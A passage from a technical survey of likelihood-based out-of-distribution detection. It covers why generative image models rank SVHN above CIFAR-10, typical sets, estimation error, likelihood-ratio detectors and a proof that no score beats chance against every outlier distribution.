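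For the constant-volume version, they derived an approximate explanation from the spread of pixel values. It assumes the two datasets have the same average image and uses a quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood around that average. The dataset with the smaller variance then has the higher expected log-likelihood. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as the narrow bell curve sits inside the wide one. They checked this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of images from both datasets. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

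The problem seems to be less common outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that it is rare in tabular data. Under the paper's definition, the problem occurs only when enough other detectors beat the likelihood score by a set margin, which excludes datasets whose outliers are hard for every method to detect.

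The image results can be interpreted in two ways. If the true density of CIFAR-10 is also high at images of house numbers, low likelihood is the wrong definition of an outlier for such data. If only the models' estimates are high there, those estimates are wrong and the definition may be fine.

### Typical sets

On the first reading, house numbers lie in a region where the density is high but P almost never produces an input. This is possible because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density.

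Information theorists describe where the probability lies with the typical set. The entropy of P, written H(P), is the average of −log p(x) over draws from P. For a small tolerance δ, the typical set consists of the sequences of N inputs that satisfy

| −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) − H(P) | ≤ δ.

For large enough N, a sequence of N independent draws from P belongs to this set with probability greater than 1−δ. A single input (N = 1) is typical if −log p(x) is within δ of the entropy.

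The guarantee concerns long sequences, but a single input with many independent coordinates behaves similarly. For a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the condition for a single input becomes

½ | ‖x‖² − d | ≤ δ,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. Typical inputs therefore lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d. With d = 3,072, that distance is 55.4, and draws are seldom more than 2 away from it. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density on the shell, but the region near the centre has so little volume that draws essentially never land there.

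Suppose now that the outliers come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate. They lie about 5.5 from the centre. A detector that flags low densities misses all of them, while one that flags densities far above or below the average catches practically all of them. The second detector could not do this in one dimension because the two bell curves overlapped too much.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that image models behave like a high-dimensional Gaussian. A model trained on FashionMNIST assigned its highest density to an all-black image, but they never saw it generate one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also proposed an outlier test based on the difference between a model's typical set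 and its high-density region.

The 2019 test computes the average −log p(x) of a batch of images and flags the batch if this average is too far above or below the average for the training images. The threshold comes from repeatedly sampling batches of the same size from held-out images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The result for batches of ten is little evidence of how well a detector would judge single images.

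The test also failed on some pairs of datasets. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, almost the same distribution of likelihoods as FashionMNIST. The test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches, even with 25 images in each. For a Glow model trained on CelebA faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold on that distance could have flagged the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the faces.

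Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality also depends on coordinates. Mapping the inputs through the cumulative distribution function makes the density 1 everywhere, so −log p(x) is 0 for every input. The entropy is also 0, so every input is typical.

### The argument for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues defend the second reading. Their first objection is that the typical-set explanation requires images of house numbers to lie inside the support of CIFAR-10, while Zhang and colleagues assume that the supports of the two datasets do not overlap.

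Overlapping supports would also allow a wrong model to detect outliers better than the true density does. This happened in their experiment with a Glow model as P and celebrity faces as outliers, where the true density gave an AUROC of 0.96. A second Glow model, trained briefly on 40,000 samples from the first, gave 0.98, even though it fitted P less well (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45). This odd result is possible because an error in the model can happen to lower the likelihood of outliers more than that of ordinary inputs.

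Their second objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider 100 independent coin tosses, each with a 75% chance of heads. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, with probability 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, but it is not typical because typical sequences contain close to 75 heads. Any particular sequence with exactly 75 heads has probability 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵, making it 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times less likely than 100 heads.

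If we replace one of the 75-head sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence, the new set has the same number of members and a slightly higher probability. It is therefore at least as good by the two criteria usually used to justify the typical set, small size and high probability. Yet under the new set, 100 heads is normal and the removed sequence is an outlier. The typical set's distinguishing property is that its members are nearly equally likely, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why an outlier detector should need that property.

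This objection shows that P alone does not single out the typical set, but the typical set may still be a good choice in practice. Flagging either 100 heads or one particular mixed sequence causes almost no false alarms. Flagging 100 heads is sensible if a broken coin that always lands heads is a more plausible fault than one that always produces that mixed sequence, which is a belief about Q.

Zhang and colleagues also show how little error a model needs in order to misrank outliers. Let P be uniform over 10⁶ points, and let Q cover 10⁴ other points, so that the supports are disjoint. The true probability is 10⁻⁶ at each point of P and zero at each point of Q. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability from P's points to Q's and spreads it evenly:

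- Each point of P gets 0.99 × 10⁻⁶.
- Each point of Q gets 0.01/10⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

Every outlier is now more likely under the model than any ordinary input. Yet the average log-likelihood of new draws from P falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of the model's samples are ordinary inputs. If Q covers only 100 points, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make every outlier more likely than any ordinary input.

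The example applies to images if the outliers occupy far less volume than the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for SVHN and MNIST, whose images are smoother than those of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, because many more combinations of pixels make a textured image than a smooth one. They add that maximum likelihood, the usual training objective, encourages models to spread probability too widely. It penalizes a model without limit for giving zero probability to something P can produce, but only mildly for giving a little probability to things P cannot produce.

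### Entropy, local features and local dimension

Other researchers have asked what house numbers have that raises their likelihood, whether or not the true density is also high there. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini et al., 2021) splits the average log-likelihood of a dataset into two parts. If p̂ is the model's estimate of the density, P̂ the distribution it describes and Q the source of the test images, then

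average of log p̂(x) under Q = −KL(Q‖P̂) − H(Q).

The KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p̂(x)) under Q, and it measures how badly the model fits Q. The entropy H(Q) does not depend on the model. A dataset with low entropy can therefore have a high average likelihood under a model that fits it badly.

Nalisnick and colleagues' figures for Glow illustrate this. The model trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers, so their entropy is at most about that. The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389 for the same images, so its KL divergence from SVHN is at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. By this measure, house numbers fit the CIFAR-10 model very badly. They still get higher likelihoods from it than CIFAR-10 images do, because CIFAR-10 images need 3.464 bits per dimension, most of which is presumably entropy.

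The same figures help explain why the CIFAR-10 model does not generate house numbers. If q(x)/p̂(x) were 2¹⁰²⁰ for every house number, the model would produce one with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. A model can therefore misrank house numbers by 3,300 bits while assigning them a total probability far smaller than the 1% in Zhang and colleagues' example.

A second line of work looks at what the models learn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows, the family of invertible models that includes Glow, learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images. In images of house numbers, neighbouring pixels vary smoothly and predictably, so a model that mostly tracks local structure gives these images high likelihoods.

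Zhang and Wischik describe two related findings. One group compared full image models with models limited to small patches and found that both gave outliers similar likelihoods. The group inferred that the two datasets share their local features. Serrà and colleagues found that images that are harder to compress tend to have lower likelihoods.

A third account is geometric. Suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over a cube of side 1, so the density there is about 1. It puts the remaining one-millionth in a thin rod outside the cube, with length 1 and a cross-section of 0.0001 by 0.0001. The rod's volume is 10⁻⁸, so its density is 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸ = 100. Points in the rod have 100 times the likelihood of points in the cube, although only one draw in a million lands there.

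The two regions differ in local dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which one can move without leaving the region. It is three in the cube and one on the rod. Smooth images may resemble the rod, since they vary in fewer independent ways than textured ones. On this account, a detector should treat inputs with high density and low local dimension as possible outliers, because the regions around them can hold very little probability.

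These three accounts can all be true at once, and each fits both readings of the CIFAR-10 result. Low entropy, smooth textures and low local dimension could raise the true density of house-number images, or raise only a model's estimate of that density.

### Which experiments separate the explanations

Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10, so no experiment on these images can compare it directly with a model's estimate. Experiments can still test narrower explanations. Nalisnick and colleagues' constant-volume model shows that the volume term is not the only cause. Their average over five models makes it unlikely that the result was an accident of one training run. However, all five models had the same design, so they could share a bias.

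Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiment is more informative. They trained five PixelCNN++ models, an improved version of PixelCNN, only to raise the likelihood of clothing images from FashionMNIST. They trained five more to also lower the likelihood of MNIST digits.

| Training | Average log-likelihood of new clothing images | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clothing only | −1550 | 0.097 |
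| Clothing, with digits pushed down | −1562 | 1.000 |

The two models fit clothing images almost equally well but rank the digits in opposite ways. A good fit to new in-distribution images is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks outliers as P does. The experiment doesn't show that the second model is more accurate. Its fit was slightly worse. It had also seen digits in training, so its perfect score isn't evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar outliers.

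Changes to model design have similar effects. Kirichenko and colleagues modified the layers of a flow so that it learned more about what an image depicts, and detection improved. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Schirrmeister and colleagues in which Glow detected outliers better after fully connected layers replaced the convolutional ones, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels. The training data had not changed, so the model's design must contribute to the ranking. This favours the local-feature account and fits the estimation-error explanation well. A defender of the typical-set explanation can reply that the altered Glow had worse likelihoods and so may have been further from P.

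Both sides predict that typicality tests will succeed, so their success does not show which side is right. If a model wrongly gives images of house numbers very high likelihoods, a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will detect them, whatever the true density is. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 2019 test this way, as a correction for model error.

The typical-set explanation is possible in principle. If P is the distribution defined by the trained Glow model, the model's density is exact, and images of house numbers do have high density under P even though they lie in regions where P has almost no probability mass. It is not known whether the distribution behind CIFAR-10 also has this property.

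In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each image before a flow computes its likelihood, with stronger perturbations for images that are less similar to a stored bank of in-distribution examples. This raises the entropy of the outliers, so they receive lower likelihoods than in-distribution images, as expected. The ranking holds even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which supports the claim that entropy controls the likelihood. It also means that the comparison with the stored examples can detect outliers without relying on anything the flow has learned about images.

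### Typicality scores from diffusion models

More recent detectors apply typicality to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To do this, the model learns the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest, at various levels of added noise. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, use this gradient to compute

T(x) = ‖gradient of log p(x)‖² / curvature of log p(x),

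where the curvature is the sum, over all coordinates, of how sharply log p(x) bends downwards. Under standard conditions the numerator and the denominator have the same average over draws from P, so T(x) should be near 1 for typical inputs. For a standard Gaussian distribution it equals ‖x‖²/d, which is near 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre.

For other distributions the typical value can differ from 1, as *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) acknowledges. If P is uniform, T(x) is 0/0. Barkley and colleagues therefore compute T for a set of in-distribution images, estimate how common each value is, and flag inputs with uncommon values. They repeat this at two noise levels and keep the result that more strongly suggests an outlier.

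The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as P. Barkley and colleagues took the first two rows from earlier work by Heng and colleagues.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood from a diffusion model | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 |
| Typicality test with Glow | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 |

The old misranking of house numbers is thus just as strong in diffusion models, which assign the house number a higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs. The asymmetry also persists, since the diffusion likelihood reaches 0.990 with SVHN as P and CIFAR-10 as the source of outliers, slightly above SCOPED's 0.971.

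SCOPED greatly improves on the likelihood for house numbers, but the older test with Glow does even better on that pair. SCOPED's main advantage is speed. It needs two evaluations of the model and two derivative computations, while the diffusion likelihood needs 1,000 evaluations. None of the three scores does much better than chance on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs from 100 classes.

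These results do not directly test the typical-set explanation, because SCOPED used a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces even when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset. T(x) then describes the density of faces, and the detector checks whether an image's T(x) is common among CIFAR-10 images. Such a score can be useful without describing the typical set of CIFAR-10.

Work from the second half of 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved for plain likelihoods. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists the "likelihood paradox" as a limitation of likelihood scores. It compares whole batches using the likelihoods at many points inside a model instead of one final number. *LACToS* (2026) reports that typicality works better than likelihood for judging whole images, especially in high dimensions, and extends typicality to small regions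 within an image.

### Density as the ideal score

Some authors still regard density as the right score and see estimating it as the only obstacle. Valdenegro-Toro calls density estimation on the training set the best possible method in theory, but warns that it is itself a difficult problem. The argument is that the density is zero outside the training distribution, so −log p(x) is infinite there and separates outliers perfectly.

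This guarantee, like that of the support definition, requires a known P and disjoint supports. In the example with two bell curves, the detector already uses the exact p, so better estimation cannot raise its AUROC of 0.063.

Zhang and Wischik consider density reasonable for finding rare draws from P, such as the LaPerm among the cats, but unsuitable for distinguishing P from another distribution.

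Bishop's rule is justified for that second task if we assume that Q spreads outliers evenly over the input space. Then q(x) is constant, and the inputs with the lowest p(x) also have the highest likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). But outliers that are evenly spread in one set of coordinates are generally uneven in another. When the engineer switches from squares to logarithms and the flagged readings move from the top of the range to the bottom, the assumption about where outliers fall has changed.

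## How the verdict depends on the outlier distribution

Once a developer states an outlier distribution Q, detection means deciding whether P or Q produced an input x. If the developer also knows both densities, a 1933 result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gives the best detector.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Consider a detector that flags x when the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is above a threshold t. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no detector with the same or a lower false alarm rate has a higher detection rate. (If many inputs have a ratio of exactly t, the detector may need to flag a random share of them to reach a given false alarm rate.)

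The false alarm rate works like a budget. Flagging a small region costs its probability under P and gains its probability under Q, so q(x)/p(x) is the gain per unit of cost. The best use of the budget is to flag the regions with the highest ratios first. The proof makes this exact:

1. Let R be the set of inputs that the ratio detector flags, and S the set that some other detector flags, with P(S) ≤ P(R).
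2. Inputs in R but not in S have q(x) ≥ t·p(x), so Q(R∖S) ≥ t·P(R∖S).
3. Inputs in S but not in R have q(x) ≤ t·p(x), so Q(S∖R) ≤ t·P(S∖R).
4. Inputs in both sets cancel, so Q(R) − Q(S) = Q(R∖S) − Q(S∖R) ≥ t·(P(R) − P(S)) ≥ 0.

The ratio gives the highest detection rate at every false alarm rate, so it also gives the highest AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik point out. It avoids the coordinate problem too, because a change of coordinates divides p(x) and q(x) by the same factor.

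### From a ratio to a probability

The ratio ranks inputs, but the probability that x is an outlier also depends on the outlier share π. Near x, outliers arrive in proportion to πq(x) and in-distribution inputs in proportion to (1−π)p(x). The probability that x came from Q, called the posterior probability, is therefore

πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1−π)p(x)).

Equivalently, the odds that x is an outlier are π/(1−π) times the likelihood ratio. The posterior rises with the ratio, so changing π changes the best threshold on the ratio but not the ranking of inputs. If missing an outlier is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, flagging an input is worthwhile when its posterior exceeds 0.1.

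### Opposite verdicts on the same inputs

Let P be the standard bell curve, N(0,1), and compare two possible outlier distributions. One is the narrow bell curve from the previous section, N(0, 0.1²), which *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) also uses as an example. The other is N(4,1), which has the same width as P but a different centre. The table gives the verdicts on the inputs 0.1 and 3.

| Outlier distribution Q | Input | q(x)/p(x) | Posterior, π = 0.5 | Posterior, π = 0.01 |
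|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N(0, 0.1²) | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| N(0, 0.1²) | 3 | about 10⁻¹⁹² | near 0 | near 0 |
| N(4, 1) | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| N(4, 1) | 3 | 54.6 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

With π = 0.5, the input 0.1 is probably an outlier if Q is the narrow distribution and almost certainly not if Q is N(4,1). The same change in Q moves the verdict on 3 from inlier to outlier. P is the same in every row, so even knowing P perfectly would not be enough to determine which input is the outlier.

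With π = 0.01, neither input is more likely than not to be an outlier. For the narrow Q, the same is true of every input, because the ratio is at most 10, reached at 0, which gives a posterior of only 0.09. For N(4,1), the ratio has no upper limit, and any input above about 3.15 is more likely than not to be an outlier.

A detector built for one Q can miss almost every outlier from the other. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best detector for the narrow Q flags inputs between −0.063 and 0.063. It catches 47% of the narrow outliers but only about 0.002% of those from N(4,1). The best detector for N(4,1) flags inputs above 1.645 and catches 99% of the outliers from N(4,1), but essentially none of the narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing likelihood-ratio scores is useful only after researchers agree on the outlier family.

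### When low likelihood is the right score

Bishop's low-likelihood rule amounts to a likelihood-ratio test with a constant q. The value of that constant changes the posterior probability that an input is an outlier, but not how inputs are ranked. With P = N(0,1) and π = 0.5, the input 3 is an outlier with probability 0.92 if outliers are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and 0.53 if they are spread evenly between −100 and 100.

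Some detectors make the same assumption without computing a density of the raw input. Two popular scores measure how far an input's features are from the nearest class centre or from the nearest training examples. Lin and Gu argue that both scores in effect estimate the density of P in feature space, and that using them alone assumes outliers are spread evenly in that space.

The low-likelihood rule is optimal whenever q(x)/p(x) rises as p(x) falls, not only when q is constant. For P = N(0,1), the wider bell curve N(0, 2²) satisfies this condition because its ratio is ½·exp(0.375x²). For the narrow curve N(0, 0.1²), the ratio rises with p(x), so the best detector flags the highest likelihoods.

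Mukherjee, Milne and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative*, define outliers in a way that often fits the low-likelihood rule. They form Q by reweighting P according to its own likelihood, so q(x)/p(x) depends on x only through p(x). Their definition also requires Q to shift the overall distribution of likelihoods downwards by a minimum amount. The low-likelihood rule is optimal if the weights always rise as the likelihood falls, but the required shift alone doesn't guarantee that they do.

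### Perturbed training data

Developers rarely know Q, so many detectors use a substitute. Zhang and Wischik show that several scores proposed as fixes for the likelihood are likelihood ratios that use different substitutes for Q.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build a substitute for the outlier distribution from the training data. They assume that each input has a background part, such as the black area around a garment, and a semantic part, such as the garment, and that the two arise independently. They then change randomly chosen positions in each training input, usually 10% to 20% of the positions. This damages the semantic part but keeps the general statistics. They train a second generative model on the damaged inputs and use it to compute q(x).

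Suppose the background of a clothing picture contributes −200 to the log-likelihood under both models, p and q, and the garment contributes −100 under p and −160 under q. The background cancels, so log(q/p) is −60. Suppose also that a handwritten digit's background contributes −100 and its semantic part −80 under both models. The digit has a higher log-likelihood under p than the clothing picture, −180 against −300, but its log ratio is also higher, at 0, so the detector correctly ranks it as more outlying.

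This ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 with FashionMNIST as P and MNIST digits as outliers, and from 0.095 to about 0.93 with CIFAR-10 as P and house numbers as outliers.

The gain was smaller on bacterial DNA. Ren and colleagues used DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as P, and from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as outliers. The plain likelihood depended heavily on a fragment's share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the class is new. The ratio reduced that dependence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755, and classes genetically closer to the known ones were harder to detect. Using the substitute assumes that outliers look like known inputs with scrambled content, but a new bacterium has intact patterns of its own, which random changes to known DNA are unlikely to reproduce.

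The method also uses some information about outliers. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of perturbation by testing on other outlier data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they report that simulated outliers can be used instead.

### Compressed length and general image models

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, take q from a file compressor. If a lossless compressor stores an image in L(x) bits, they set q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), just as a three-bit code suits one of eight equally likely messages. The score is then

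log₂(q(x)/p(x)) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

An image's score is the number of bits per dimension the trained model needs for it minus the number the compressor needs. In the earlier example, Glow averaged 2.389 for house numbers and 3.464 for CIFAR-10 images. If a compressor needed 2.0 and 4.0, the scores would be 0.39 and −0.54, and the house numbers would correctly look more outlying.

This substitute assumes that outliers are images a general-purpose compressor can encode in few bits. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 much more closely, the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to only 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even 0.736 is too favourable, because Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with the training images, and new CIFAR-10 images also looked like outliers by that comparison, with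 an AUROC of 0.618.

The result can depend heavily on the compressor. When Glow was trained on FashionMNIST and tested with MNIST digits as outliers, the AUROC was 0.493 using JPEG2000, 0.841 using PNG and 0.997 using FLIF. The trained model and the test images were the same each time, and only q changed.

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) replaces the compressor with a generative model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small web pictures, so the assumed outliers are ordinary web images. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow model of P, alone and with three choices of q.

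| P | Outliers | Likelihood only | PNG | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When house numbers are the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 photographs are the outliers, the plain likelihood already works well, and dividing it by the PNG probability makes detection worse. The photographs are hard to compress, so their PNG probability is low, and dividing by it raises their scores.

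The general model also has to match the model of P in design. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR images far better than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller. If PixelCNN++ supplies q and Glow supplies p, the ratio is high for CIFAR-10 images, so the detector flags them instead of the house numbers. If both models are Glow, they share most of their errors, which largely cancel in the ratio.

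Even the matched pair does little better than chance at detecting CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 is P. This points to errors in the estimated densities, which may be a bigger problem here than the choice of q. If P never produces the CIFAR-10 classes, an exact p(x) would be zero on those images and the ratio would separate them perfectly.

### Outlier exposure

A developer can also train the detector directly on examples of outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a classifier and continue its training on two kinds of data:

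- On labelled images from P, the classifier learns to give the correct class a high probability, as before.
- On images from an auxiliary dataset, it learns to give every class the same probability. The penalty is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the classifier's output, multiplied by a weight λ.

If a cat-and-dog classifier outputs 0.99 and 0.01 for an auxiliary picture of an airplane, its cross-entropy against the uniform distribution is 2.31. Outputting 0.5 and 0.5 reduces it to 0.69, the minimum. After training, the detector flags inputs whose largest class probability is low.

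This procedure makes the largest class probability depend on a likelihood ratio. Let r = q(x)/p(x), with q now the density of the auxiliary data, and suppose that only one of k classes is possible for x under P. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the objective is lowest when that class gets the probability

(1 + λr/k) / (1 + λr).

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the value Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, the probability is 1 at r = 0, 0.55 at r = 2 and 0.19 at r = 18. The detector therefore ranks such inputs by r. An ambiguous input from P gets a low probability even at r = 0, so the score reflects both r and ordinary uncertainty about the class.

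Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, with the CIFAR images removed, as auxiliary data for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The average AUROC over several kinds of outlier rose from 0.893 to 0.978. The test outliers could differ considerably from the auxiliary data. For example, a classifier of house numbers learned to detect emojis after exposure to natural photographs. Exposure to sentences from Wikipedia raised a film-review sentiment classifier's average AUROC for detecting outliers from 0.616 to 0.893.

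Artificial outliers were less useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images with added noise as auxiliary data, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method is also less effective when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. Random natural images helped little on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured products in which the anomalies are defective items that look far more like intact ones than like random photographs.

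A simpler version trains a separate classifier to distinguish samples of P from samples of the substitute Q. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier outputs q/(p+q), the posterior for π = 0.5, so its odds equal the likelihood ratio. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) applies this to street scenes, using unrelated objects pasted into the pictures as outliers.

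The classifier learns the ratio only where it has training data, and real outliers may fall elsewhere. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to separate clothing pictures from perturbed versions of them. In principle it estimates the same kind of ratio as their pair of generative models, yet its AUROC on MNIST digits was 0.455. Digits resemble neither training set, so a classifier that separates the two sets well may still rank digits badly.

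Hölle and colleagues reduce this problem with a classifier that also estimates how much evidence supports its answer, and whose output moves towards 0.5 where evidence is scarce. On a test set with real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, a standard classifier set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels also flagged 6.6% of ordinary pixels, compared with 1.2% for their classifier.

Caution would be a mistake if the substitute were the real Q. In a simpler demonstration by Hölle and colleagues, P = N(−0.4, 1) and Q = N(0.4, 1), so the exact ratio of Q to P is exp(0.8x), and the correct posterior for Q at x = 6 is 0.992. They describe the standard classifier as overconfident far from the training data, but a confident answer there is wrong only if the outliers encountered in use come from some other distribution.

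### A language model before and after fine-tuning

Text detectors can use a base language model, which many developers already have, as a substitute for the outlier distribution. A company that wants a model for legal documents usually starts with a base model trained on a huge range of text and fine-tunes it on legal documents. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2025) uses the fine-tuned model's probability as p(x) and the base model's as q(x). A text is suspicious if fine-tuning made it less likely, or raised its probability less than it raised that of typical legal text.

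This assumes that outliers are ordinary human language from other domains. When P was newsgroup posts and the outliers were short sentences from film reviews, the likelihood from Llama-7B had an AUROC of 0.008, because language models give shorter texts higher probabilities. The ratio cancels most of the effect of length, and its AUROC was 1.000.

The ratio did worse than the likelihood on spam text messages, with an AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.960. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to get past filters. The base model also finds these messages unlikely, so q(x) is low for the inputs the detector should flag. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on spam, so that q described the actual outliers, the AUROC rose to 1.000.

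The ratio failed in a different way on short questions. For a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, it had an AUROC of only 0.130 on general yes/no questions. The AUROC rose to 0.751 when the model answered each question and the ratio was computed for the answer given the question. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, however, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.131 on yes/no questions, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.888.

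Lin and Gu use Wikipedia as the substitute, without a generative model. They score an input by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data minus a multiple of its distance to its nearest neighbours in Wikipedia. On four datasets of requests to automated assistants, this raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.035 over the training distance alone. The outliers in those datasets were requests of other types, which need not resemble encyclopedia text.

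### The outliers that an entropy score assumes

Some detectors never mention Q. One example flags an input when the entropy H of the classifier's class probabilities is high, meaning that the classifier is unsure of the class. Zhang and Wischik show that this too is a likelihood-ratio test, with the substitute

q(x) ∝ e^H · p(x).

Dividing by p(x) leaves e^H, which ranks inputs as the entropy does. For the cat-and-dog classifier, e^H is 1.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 1.99 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. This Q therefore produces the same photographs as P, and an airplane only if P does. Relative to P, it gives ambiguous animals almost twice the weight of clear ones.

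The entropy does not determine this Q uniquely. Any other positive, increasing function of H can replace e^H without changing the ranking. For example, e^(10H) gives a Q that favours ambiguous photographs more strongly. For any bounded score s(x), we can likewise choose a positive, increasing function g and set q(x) ∝ g(s(x))·p(x). Every such score is therefore the best possible detector for some outlier distribution.

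Zhang and Wischik knew of no work on what the entropy score's implied outliers look like, but the formula shows that they come from within the support of P. The lemma therefore gives no reason to expect the score to work on airplanes. Whether it does depends on how the classifier happens to respond to unfamiliar images.

### Why a worse model of P can detect better

The likelihood ratio also explains why Zhang and colleagues' partly trained Glow model detected celebrity faces better than the true density did, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Zhang and colleagues made this model smaller than the one that defined P and stopped its training after 50 passes through the data.

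The true density is the best model of P, but the best score for detecting faces is q(x)/p(x). If a wrong model's density were proportional to p(x)/q(x), it would assign the lowest likelihoods to the inputs with the highest q(x)/p(x), so by the lemma no detector could do better against that Q. An error that moves a model part of the way towards p/q can also improve detection. In the experiment, the partly trained model gave both kinds of image lower likelihoods than the true density did, but the drop was larger for the faces.

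A density that misdescribes P can detect outliers better than the true density, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let P be N(0,1) with density p, and let the outliers come from N(3, 2²) with density q. The density proportional to p(x)/q(x) is normal with mean −1 and variance 4/3. It is clearly wrong for P, since its centre has moved away from the outliers, but flagging inputs with low likelihood under it gives an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the true density.

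If the outliers come from N(−3, 2²) instead, the true density still scores 0.89, but the wrong model falls to 0.72.

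## Why no detector beats chance against every outlier distribution

Every detector in the previous section worked against some outliers and failed against others. Zhang and colleagues proved that, unless the outlier family is restricted, every score of the usual kind does no better than chance against some outlier distributions. The proof holds even for scores that use exact knowledge of P, so more training data would not remove the limit.

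### Scores that merge inputs

Their Proposition 1 requires that, with positive probability under P, the score does not determine the input, meaning that several inputs P can produce share the same score. Some Q other than P then has the same score distribution as P. Any rule based only on the score flags draws from P and Q equally often, so the detection rate equals the false positive rate a at every threshold and the AUROC is 0.5.

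Suppose P produces only four inputs, and the score is −log p(x).

| Input | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.30 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Under both distributions the score is 0.92 with probability 0.8 and 2.30 with probability 0.2. A detector that flags the higher score has a false alarm rate of 20% and a detection rate of 20%.

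The general proof builds such a Q for any score that meets the condition:

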